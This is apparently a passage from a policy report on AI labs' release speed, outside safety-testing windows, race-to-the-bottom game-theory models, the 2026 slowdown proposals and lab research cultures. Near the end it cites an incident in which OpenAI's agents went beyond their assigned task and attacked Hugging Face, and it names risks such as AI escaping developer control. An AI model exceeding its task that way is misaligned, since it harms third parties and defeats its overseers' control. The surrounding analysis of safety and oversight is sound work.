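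A technical problem with Gemini 3.5 Pro seems a more likely explanation for Google's slow year than the replacement effect. Holding Gemini back would not have protected Search, because ChatGPT and Claude had hundreds of millions of users between them by 2026. Google had also announced a date for the model before dropping it. Kavukcuoglu, however, described the decision to drop it as a matter of priorities.

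### Counting new flagships

Developers also release small models, updates and special versions, so a comparison of release speed needs a rule for which models count. In the table below, a model counts as a flagship release if it scored higher on the ECI than every earlier model from the same developer. Models released on the same day or on consecutive days count as one release. The dates and scores come from Epoch AI and cover January 2024 to 13 August 2026. The last column shows the number of dates on which the developer released any model in the data, including small ones.

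| Developer | Flagships, 2024 | Flagships, 2025 | Flagships, 2026 to 13 August | Median days between flagships | Release dates for all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5 | 5 | 3 | 57 | 24 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 5 | 4 | 73 | 17 |
| Google | 3 | 4 | 2 | 86 | 24 |
| Meta | 2 | 1 | 3 | 96 | 8 |
| xAI | 1 | 3 | 3 | 97 | 9 |

OpenAI and Anthropic have the shortest intervals between flagship models. If every model is counted, though, Google releases as often as OpenAI and much more often than Anthropic. Google is clearly able to release models quickly, but many of them have been small or mid-sized, such as the Flash series, and it has improved its best model less often.

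Small differences in score can change the count. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 161.1 in July 2026, does not count because GPT-5.5 Pro had scored 161.7 in April. Each score has a margin of error of about plus or minus three points. An August 2024 update to GPT-4o counts, although it raised OpenAI's best score by only a quarter of a point.

The data also leave out some models, such as the February 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and a few dates are doubtful. xAI's Grok-3 mini appears under June 2025, but another Epoch AI table lists its publication date as February 2025. The medians for Meta and xAI are based on only five and six intervals, respectively.

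xAI released three flagships in the six months after SpaceX bought it, as many as in the whole of 2025. That is weak evidence that joining a larger company speeds up releases, because Musk ran xAI both before and after. The first of the three also came out only 15 days after the announcement, so xAI must have developed it as an independent company.

Google caught up after mid-August. By the end of November, it had released two new top models (Argon and Carbon), as had OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra) and Anthropic (Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2).

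In *The Release Clock*, Segreto (2026) used a different rule and found a much sharper acceleration. He counted 67 flagship releases by seven developers from March 2023 to July 2026. The average gap between releases by any of the seven fell from 38 days in 2023 to 8 days in 2026, but he attributed much of that to the growing number of competitors. Anthropic's own average gap fell from 116 days in 2024 to 29 in 2026, and OpenAI's fell from 103 to 35. Google's gap widened in 2026.

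Epoch AI's data support the acceleration at Anthropic but not the one at OpenAI, which had eight release dates in 2024, ten in 2025 and six in the first seven and a half months of 2026. Epoch AI's and Segreto's counts differ mainly over 2024. Segreto's average gap of 103 days implies only three or four releases that year, so Segreto probably left out most of the updates that OpenAI made to GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o without renaming them. By 2026 OpenAI was giving such updates their own version numbers, so some of its apparent acceleration may be due to a change in naming.

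### Meta's missing year

Meta is a useful second case because AI does not threaten its main business in the way it threatens Google's. Stratechery classed AI as "sustaining" for Meta, meaning that it improves what the company already sells, in this case by choosing posts and adverts more accurately. If the replacement effect were the main reason that integrated firms release slowly, Meta should release faster than Google, but it went a year without a new flagship model.

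Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 to a poor reception. Critics accused the company of gaming a public leaderboard to make the model look better than it was, and Meta delayed a larger model it had planned as its flagship. Several reorganisations had already left people outside the company unsure who was in charge of what. Zuckerberg then personally recruited for a new group of about 50 people, offering some researchers hundreds of millions of dollars.

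The group's first model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026, 368 days after Llama 4. Segreto overlooked it and wrote in July that Meta had still not released another frontier language model. Muse Spark scored 19.5 points higher on the ECI than the best Llama 4 model. Updates followed in July and August, and the stronger Muse Wonder series came out in October.

Meta's advertising income let Zuckerberg replace the team and wait to release a new model. A lab that depended on Llama for revenue might have released a weaker model just to have a product. Company structure explains that difference, but the failure that made the wait necessary seems to have come from management and research.

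### Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot

In China, the integrated firm Alibaba competes with independent labs under the same limits on imported chips. Moonshot first appears in Epoch AI's data on 12 July 2025, so the next table covers the 13 months from then to 13 August 2026 and uses the same counting rule.

| Developer | Kind | Flagships | Release dates for all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Independent | 7 | 11 |
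| OpenAI | Independent | 6 | 11 |
| DeepSeek | Independent | 5 | 5 |
| Moonshot | Independent | 5 | 6 |
| Alibaba | Integrated | 5 | 11 |
| Google | Integrated | 3 | 9 |
| Meta | Integrated | 3 | 3 |
| xAI | Independent, then integrated | 3 | 5 |

Alibaba released as many flagships as either Chinese lab, and about twice as many models in all. Being part of a large company has evidently not slowed it down. A good model can bring customers to Alibaba's cloud business without displacing its existing products, so the replacement effect should be weak for Alibaba.

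However, the Chinese developers may not be a fair guide to the American ones. Epoch AI found that since 2023, Chinese models have reached a given level of capability an average of seven months after American ones. A developer that follows others knows which methods work, and it can release a new best model of its own without beating the world's best.

In these 13 months the two American labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, released 13 flagships, and Google and Meta released six. If each of those 19 releases had been equally likely to come from either pair, a split at least that uneven would have happened about one time in six. This check is rough because companies plan releases instead of making them at random, but it shows that so few companies can't prove much. OpenAI and Anthropic improved their best models more often than Google and Meta over this period, but the counts don't show that being independent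 was the reason, and Alibaba is evidence that it may not have been.

### How long outsiders get to test a model

A developer can release sooner by training faster or by waiting less afterward. The wait is hard to measure because companies seldom publish when training ended. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 about seven months before the model's launch in March 2023. It announced o3, a reasoning model, in December 2024 and released it 117 days later, though the company may have trained the model further in between.

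More figures exist for outside testing. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects them from developers' and testers' reports. Miclchen used Claude for the research and checked some of the results by hand. METR, which appears in the table, is a nonprofit that tests whether models can carry out long tasks on their own. SecureBio tests for biological risks, and the UK's AI Security Institute is a government body.

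| Model | Release | Tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Outside experts | About 2.5 months before launch |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days to three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
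| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Testing periods have been much shorter since late 2024 than for GPT-4o, but they have not shrunk steadily. METR had three times as long to test GPT-5 as GPT-4.5. The rows also measure different things, since the GPT-4o figure covers a large group of experts who saw several versions of the model, while the later ones mostly cover a single organisation. Developers also test their own models, sometimes for much longer.

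Even so, some of these periods were too short for the work. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, received a version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the release. It decided not to give a formal assessment because the necessary experiments would have taken too long to design. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks. None of the testing periods in the table after GPT-4o's was that long, although METR first had access to GPT-5 four weeks before its launch.

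These figures cannot show which kind of developer tests for longer, because almost all of them concern OpenAI and Anthropic. The only Google model in the collection is Gemini 1.5 Pro, which outside groups tested in 2024 for "a number of weeks". By 2026, Google may have been shortening the time it waited before releasing a model. Shortly before Gemini 4 came out, Kavukcuoglu told an interviewer that Google wanted to release an early result of post-training as soon as possible.

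Both kinds of developer now also release their strongest models in stages, which makes the release date less exact. OpenAI began a phased release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). Organisations got it before ChatGPT subscribers, and OpenAI said it had taken extra time to meet its safety and alignment standards (NDTV Profit, 2026, *ChatGPT-6 Astra*). Playtech reported that Google gave Carbon to cybersecurity specialists first and planned to adjust its safeguards after their feedback. A staged release gives the developer some of the information that longer testing would have provided, but people use the model while the developer is still learning about it.

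### Faster releases and faster progress

Releasing models more often does not mean improving them faster. Since September 2024, the best score on the ECI has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without the step-by-step reasoning that OpenAI introduced that month. A developer keeping up with the 14-point trend could release a model slightly more than one point better every month, or one seven points better every six months. Either way, its customers would have equally capable models at the end of each half-year.

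The companies that released most often did not always improve most. From the end of 2024 to mid-August 2026, OpenAI's best score rose by 19 points over eight flagships. Meta's rose by 26 points over four, mostly because of Muse Spark. Google gained 22 points, xAI 25 and Anthropic 28. OpenAI gained the least partly because it started from the highest score, and catching up is easier than leading. OpenAI also set ten of the 13 records in the overall index between September 2024 and June 2026, while Google set two and Anthropic one.

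The delay between finishing a model and releasing it can also change over time. Suppose two companies each release a model every 60 days, but one releases its models a month after finishing them and the other waits six months. Their release records would look the same, although the second company would have much stronger models internally than it offers customers. If it then cut its delay to one month, it would release several models in quick succession and seem to speed up, without training any of them faster.

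LaMDA was an internal model of this kind for 18 months, and Anthropic created another such gap in 2026 by holding back Mythos Preview. Google's run of releases that autumn may partly reflect a shorter delay. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026) lists three Gemini 4 models, Neon, Carbon and Hydrogen, for that month alone. Google must have been developing Carbon and Argon side by side, because it announced Carbon only four weeks after Argon's first release, too little time to train and test a frontier model from scratch.

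## Does competition make developers less careful, and can one slow down alone?

A developer that spends an extra month testing a finished model gives its competitors a month to catch up or pull further ahead. If every developer reasons this way, each may test less than it would like. Researchers have built mathematical models of this problem since at least 2013. In most of them, competition makes developers less careful, and a developer that slows down alone falls behind while removing only part of the danger. The models differ on whether competitors can restrain each other without a government, mainly because they are built on different assumptions about what developers can see and how they can respond.

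### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out a model that later work still cites. In it, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

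A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a competitor's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a competitor's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ. Winning instead of a competitor is worth s × e, because the AI works only with probability s. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens when se/μ = 1/n. Its safety level is then s = μ/(en), or 1 (complete safety) if that result is above 1.

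If the importance of skill (μ) and the enmity between teams (e) are both set to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. Halving the enmity lowers it to zero for two teams and to 60% for five. Raising μ also lowers it, because teams gain less from cutting corners when skill matters more.

More information makes this race more dangerous. If the two teams can see each other's capability, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because the leader falls behind if its safety level exceeds its lead, and two randomly chosen teams are on average only a third of a point apart.

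### What a month's lead is worth

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much faster labs would race than under a shared speed limit. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab spends 5% of its compute on safety and chooses how to split the rest between research on more capable models and serving customers. More research ends the period sooner, which leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up before each new level of danger.

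One of three equally placed labs would gain 2.75% of its value by finishing a month earlier. Receiving its profits sooner accounts for 0.25%, at a discount rate of 3% a year. The other 2.5% comes from a better chance of winning a commercial prize, meaning leadership of the market. In Gan's calibration, a month's head start raises that chance from 33.3% to about 35%, and the prize makes up half of the industry's value.

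A catastrophe at any of the three labs would destroy the value of all of them, so a lab that slows down protects its competitors as well as itself. But it counts only its own third of the benefit and ignores the rest, which Gan calls the hazard externality. One lab's delay also removes only a third of the danger that a delay by all three would remove. A lab will therefore accept a month's delay only if the delay is worth about 8.3% to the industry, three times the 2.75% it must be worth to the lab.

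Now suppose a common rule sets the same research share for all three labs. No lab can get ahead, so speed no longer affects who wins the prize, and the labs together count all of the danger they would face. They accept a month's delay whenever it lowers the danger by at least 0.25 percentage points. The percentages measure cumulative hazard, which is the sum of the hazard in each month. A hazard of 1% a month for a year adds up to 12%, which makes a catastrophe about 11% likely.

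With N labs, the racing hurdle is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The hurdle rises with the number of labs because each lab causes a smaller share of the danger and can take the prize from more competitors.

| Case | Hurdle (% a month) | Compute spent on research | Takeoff period (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
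|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Three labs, speed has no effect on the prize | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Two racing labs | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 10.6 | 95% (the maximum) | 14.6 | 81% |

None of these figures is an estimate of what real labs will do. The model produced the 69 months, but Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed the discount rate and the size of the prize. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on research, and set the strength of the contest so that the model produced that share.

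The results change a good deal with the inputs. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the racing hurdle falls from 8.3% to 1.7% a month. If that chance is below about 12%, even the strongest competition would not make labs race as hard as Gan assumed. In surveys that Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimates of the danger are 5% to 10%, though the researchers were not assuming a full-speed takeoff.

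It is also unclear whether the contest or the externality matters more, because the answer depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule if it is removed first, but only 39% if the externality has already been removed.

Research nearly halts under a common rule partly because the model leaves out the income labs would earn from customers along the way, so waiting reduces their payoff by only 3% a year. Gan also tried a rule that could delay the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months, and the chance of catastrophe fell only to 47%. Any delay helps only if safety knowledge grows with time. Otherwise, waiting would just lengthen the labs' exposure to danger, and even a common rule would not slow them.

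In this model, one lab can lower the risk by itself, but it gives up most of its chance of winning. If it cut its research share to 0.06%, its two competitors would cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves. Gan's formulas imply that the restrained lab would finish about four years after the others and that its chance of winning the prize would drop from one in three to about one in 80.

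A short delay lowers a lab's chance of winning far less. A lab that finished a month late would have a 31.7% chance of the prize, down from 33.3%. Real developers have delayed training for about that long. OpenAI paused the training of GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks, The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reported, and Anthropic put off a training run by more than a month.

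### When competitors can respond

Each lab in Gan's model picks one research share for the whole period, so it cannot punish a competitor that breaks a promise. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can do so because each sees the other's progress and can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate, g, which is slower than the firms' top speed of 1. There is no danger while the better of the two firms' AI systems stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster may end both firms' profits.

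A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its competitor's. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety research, capability grows faster by 1 − g, and their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When the danger from racing is below (1 − g)(α − β), both firms prefer to race, and no agreement to keep pace with safety research can last. A firm whose competitor is already racing gains more from racing, (1 − g)α, because slowing down would not slow its competitor. When the danger exceeds (1 − g)α, racing is no longer stable, since a firm would do better to slow down for a while whatever its competitor did.

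When the danger is between the two thresholds, the firms can settle into either both racing or both holding back, because each does what it expects the other to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1 and the danger is 0.9. Both firms would be better off if both held back, but a leader that holds back while its competitor races earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced too.

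The firms can enforce restraint by threatening to race forever if either one speeds up. The threat works only if each firm quickly notices when the other speeds up. A firm that develops models in secret can build a lead before the other responds, so at moderate levels of danger, restraint fails if the delay between development and release is too long. Google, for example, kept LaMDA largely internal for 18 months, and Anthropic held back Mythos Preview. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who track internal models could make restraint easier to sustain.

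Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about information because the teams in their model choose once and never compete again. In a single race like that, knowing that a competitor is close increases the temptation to cut corners, whereas in a long contest the same knowledge lets each side catch the other cheating. Today's market looks more like the long contest, with new flagship models every two or three months. If AI that improves itself gave the leader a permanent advantage, the last stage would look more like the single race, and openness might do harm.

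*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of competitors affects safety. Firms in the model race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, and divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed and a catastrophe becomes more likely. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each firm expects AGI to harm it more than help it. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race, so it may as well try to win.

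Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can still lower the risk, because they spend some of those resources on safety. Limiting compute could therefore raise the risk in such a market.

| Model | What each developer chooses | Response to competitors | What one developer's restraint achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | A safety level, once | None | A safer AI if it wins, but a smaller chance of winning |
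| Gan | A research share, fixed for the whole period | None during the period | About a quarter of the benefit of a common rule |
| Fudenberg and Koh | A speed, at every moment | Immediate, unless development is secret | Lasting safety if the danger is high enough and the other firm reciprocates |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | A split of scarce resources between speed and safety | Slows down after a credible commitment | A safer race, if competitors believe the commitment |

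Gan is less hopeful than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that one lab's slowdown would lead others to slow down. In Gan's baseline, a small slowdown by one lab leaves its competitors' speed unchanged, and if the prize were smaller, they would speed up. The models include the harm a catastrophe would do to developers but not to everyone else, so even a pace that suited all the labs could be too fast for the public.

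### A race game with 338 players

Few experiments have tested whether people behave as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe and moved one step, or chose Unsafe and moved one and a half steps. Choosing Unsafe also earned 1.4 points more, whatever the other player did. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead when it ended won 100 points but might then suffer a setback and lose everything.

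Each group had a maximum setback risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. The winner's risk was that maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, so a winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) later used the same rules to test language models.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. Their general attitude to risk, measured separately, also did not predict their choices.

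The researchers then searched the data for other patterns. After an opponent chose Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round nearly doubled. Players who had fallen behind also chose Unsafe more often, but this result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses (p = 0.048, against 0.113 in the other), and it did not hold for players who had just chosen Unsafe. Because the researchers found these patterns after their planned tests had failed, a new experiment is needed to confirm them.

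Players who were behind may have had another reason to take risks. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could collect the extra 1.4 points a round without worrying about one. The experiment could not test the hazard externality, because a setback never harmed the opponent. Since every pair competed, it also could not show whether people would have been more careful without a competitor. It does offer some support for Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that one side's recklessness provokes the other's.

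### When customers punish carelessness

Competition can also make products safer. If a lab's coding agent deletes a business's files, the business can move to another lab within days, so labs have to prevent such accidents to keep their customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic's aim as a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. OpenAI's withdrawal of the unreliable GPT-6.1 fits this argument.

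Customers put much less pressure on developers to be careful when the harm falls on someone else. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, separates accidents that injure a product's buyers from those that injure third parties. The market adds to the legal pressure on a company to prevent the first kind, but it adds little for the second, least of all where the harm is catastrophic. If a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients harmed are not the lab's customers, and those customers may see no reason to leave. Even buyers can reward safety only if they can judge it, and the seller usually knows more about it than they do.

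Courts can make a lab pay for harm to outsiders, but only up to what it owns. A lab with $1 trillion in assets that caused $5 trillion of damage could pay for at most a fifth of it, so it would have no financial reason to consider the rest. A bad accident would also hurt the whole industry's reputation, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power in 1979, and the lab responsible would bear only part of that loss.

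Trout proposes requiring developers to insure against catastrophic harm, ideally through a single specialised insurer that they own together. The insurer would inspect each developer and charge careless ones more. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, but the company did not fund the research.

Competition should therefore improve reliability and the protection of customers' data. It is a poor safeguard against the dangers that the racing models address, such as an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon or that escapes its developer's control.

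### How ownership might change the incentives

None of these models distinguishes an independent lab from a division of a large firm. One can infer from their logic that ownership could matter through a developer's other assets, its patience and the value it puts on winning, but the papers don't test this.

An integrated firm has more to lose in a catastrophe than an independent lab. Suppose one of Gan's three labs also owned an older business worth as much as its stake in AI. If a catastrophe would destroy that business but a competitor's success would not, the lab's hurdle would halve to about 4.1% a month. Courts could also collect more from such a firm.

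But the firm might lose its older business to whichever competitor won the race. In that case the business becomes part of the prize, and the hurdle rises to about 10.1%. This would apply to Google if a better chatbot could take Search's users, but not if Search were secure. Arrow's model likewise assumed a secure monopolist, while Gilbert and Newbery's assumed a threatened one.

A firm's other assets can also make a competitor's win less painful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which extends Armstrong and colleagues' model, notes that a firm may prefer losing the race to seeing a disaster damage the wider economy. Google also owns part of Anthropic and rents computers to it, so it would share in Anthropic's success, which lowers its "enmity" in the 2013 model's terms. Anthropic owns nothing comparable in Google.

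Patience encourages restraint in both recent models that include it. A lab that must soon raise money behaves as if it had a high discount rate, because profits that arrive after the money runs out are worth little to it. If all three labs in Gan's model discounted the future at 12% a year instead of 3%, the hurdle would rise from 8.3% to 10.5%. OpenAI and Anthropic have enough cash to be patient for now, but Anthropic's computing payments grow steeply after 2027. An integrated firm can draw on older profits for longer, unless its shareholders demand quick returns.

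The value of winning has a larger effect. When Gan cut the prize from half of the industry's value to a quarter, racing labs reduced their research share from 50% to about 8%, and the chance of catastrophe fell to 49%. When the prize was three-quarters of the industry's value, they raced at the maximum. A lab with no other business has more to lose by not finishing first than Microsoft or Amazon, which can earn money by selling whichever model wins. But first place is worth less to everyone if customers keep switching between labs every few weeks.

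On balance, this reasoning suggests that an integrated firm with a secure older business would race less hard than an independent lab. It doesn't support the same conclusion about a firm whose older business is under threat.

### The 2026 proposals for slowing down

By mid-2026, developers were describing the problem in much the same terms used in the models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in June Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development, and OpenAI said that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules. Fortune (2026) reported that on 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, published a petition, "Pacing the Frontier".

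The petition, as quoted in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" required for a slowdown. The signatories wanted these tools ready before they were needed, and did not demand an immediate slowdown.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that no lab could risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated. The labs Gan describes face this dilemma, so a voluntary promise to slow down would not hold. A rule that binds all of them would work. Publishing every lab's capability research at once would also work, because no lab could then get ahead, though Gan notes that real releases fall short of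 this. The firms Fudenberg and Koh describe have an easier problem at intermediate levels of danger. Each would keep an agreement if it were confident that the other was keeping it, so reliable inspection might be enough.

Dario Amodei's proposal of 12 September relies on inspection and rules. He wrote that AI had begun to help build its successors, and cited an incident in which OpenAI's agents went beyond their assigned task and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. He argued that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent that time making AI safe.

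The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes the plan. First, each developer would give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access its own employees have. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek a wider international agreement.

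Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, evaluators shorten the time in which a developer can race in secret, provided that competitors learn what the evaluators find. Limits on progress are harder to arrange because competition law generally stops competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination would need government support.

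That support did not come at first. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

Some critics suspected that Anthropic was promoting itself before its stock-market listing, or that rules would protect the leading companies from newcomers. Self-interest is a plausible motive, but it does not show that the plan would fail. Bueno de Mesquita noted that firms may want common rules because the rules would let them keep up with competitors without sacrificing safety. A rule that served the labs could also make the public safer, though customers might lose some of the benefits of competition.

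On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the president. According to Gan, each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and signs of misalignment, have an internal team check that these controls work, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. It does not address how fast companies may develop AI, and no Chinese developer signed it.

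In Gan's model, the accord would not slow the race, because each lab would gain as much from speed as before. It could still make the race less dangerous by increasing safety work. If every lab raised the share of its compute devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%, even though the labs would respond by also putting more compute into research. Under Fudenberg and Koh's model, audits could also help by reassuring each company about the others. But the accord does not require companies to publish the results, so competitors may learn little from them.

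In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation and listed steps Anthropic had already taken towards them.

On 30 November, OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that labs agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and raise that limit only when developers show that their safeguards are adequate, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The proposed limit resembles the safety threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Labs could still race to reach it, but they would then gain nothing from speed until safety work caught up.

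Such a limit needs a measure of capability, and OpenAI suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and a perplexity of ten is equivalent to choosing the next piece of text from ten equally likely options.

On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to work with OpenAI. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected a perplexity limit to push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. A lab could then make its models more capable without exceeding the limit, and its competitors could not accuse it of a breach.

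## How do research cultures differ?

Researchers at AI companies can publish what they find, leave for a competitor or criticise their employer in public. Models of an AI race leave this out when they treat each developer as a single decision-maker. Outsiders can count these choices, at least roughly, so they are better evidence of a company's culture than its mission statement. Anthropic is unusual on several of these measures, while OpenAI is often closer to Google DeepMind than to Anthropic.

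### What the companies publish

Google has published far more research than the independent labs. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted 969 papers on generative AI from Google and DeepMind together, 64 from OpenAI and 62 from Anthropic. Size explains some of this 15-fold difference, because the count covers all of Google. But the count probably leaves out much of DeepMind's science outside generative AI, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

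The independent labs do better on safety and reliability research. Anthropic and OpenAI received more citations for their work in that field than Google DeepMind, and all three received far more than the leading universities. Citations partly reflect fame, though, because researchers want to read what the makers of ChatGPT and Claude write about their own models.

Counts of papers also miss some of the labs' work. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) collected safety papers from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI for January 2022 to July 2024, but left out anything the companies shared in another form. Anthropic and OpenAI often report safety results on their own blogs.

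DeepMind made publishing harder in 2025. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the Financial Times reported that April that the company had introduced stricter vetting, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists. "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a researcher who could not imagine DeepMind now releasing the transformer papers, which described the design behind today's language models. Researchers also said the company had held back work that showed Google's models performing poorly or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.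 DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing.

Competitors can release several new models in six months, so a paper delayed that long may describe a technique they have already found themselves.

OpenAI had already become secretive by 2023, when its report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, design or training data. According to *Real-World Gaps*, Google's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. This was before the reported embargo but after ChatGPT had set off commercial competition in language models.

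Meta was the most open of the large American developers until 2025. It let people download its Llama models, and its research lab, FAIR, published widely. In July 2025, three months after Llama 4's poor reception, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly. Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division that October, some of them at FAIR. Yann LeCun, who founded FAIR, announced in November that he was leaving to start a company.

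Google and Meta could share their research without hurting their profits when those profits came from advertising and nobody was selling chatbots. Both still had that advertising income when they became more secretive, so competition seems to affect openness more than ownership does.

### Research far from any product

DeepMind built its reputation on projects with no obvious product, such as AlphaFold and AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go. Nolan (2026) interviewed current and former staff for *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* and reported that DeepMind has since organised itself more tightly around Gemini. One former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google".

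The AlphaFold2 paper, which helped make DeepMind famous, lists 29 authors, 13 of whom have left the company. DeepMind also reassigned most of the original authors in the year to July 2026, but not all of them went to Gemini. Some moved to genomics, enzyme design, nuclear fusion or Alphabet's drug-discovery company, Isomorphic Labs. DeepMind has therefore kept a scientific programme wider than its chatbot business.

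The independent labs are also becoming more commercial. Epoch AI found that, in about a year, sales and related jobs rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open positions and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Job advertisements show where a company is growing, not how its existing staff spend their time. But a lab that fills almost a third of its vacancies with people who sell or install its products is no longer mainly a research organisation.

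Both labs have also moved into pure mathematics. An Anthropic mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis with an unreleased version of Claude, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other problems. The companies can't sell these results, but they are good advertising for the models. Both used general-purpose models, whereas AlphaFold was a specialised system that needed a dedicated team.

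### Who leaves, and how many replace them

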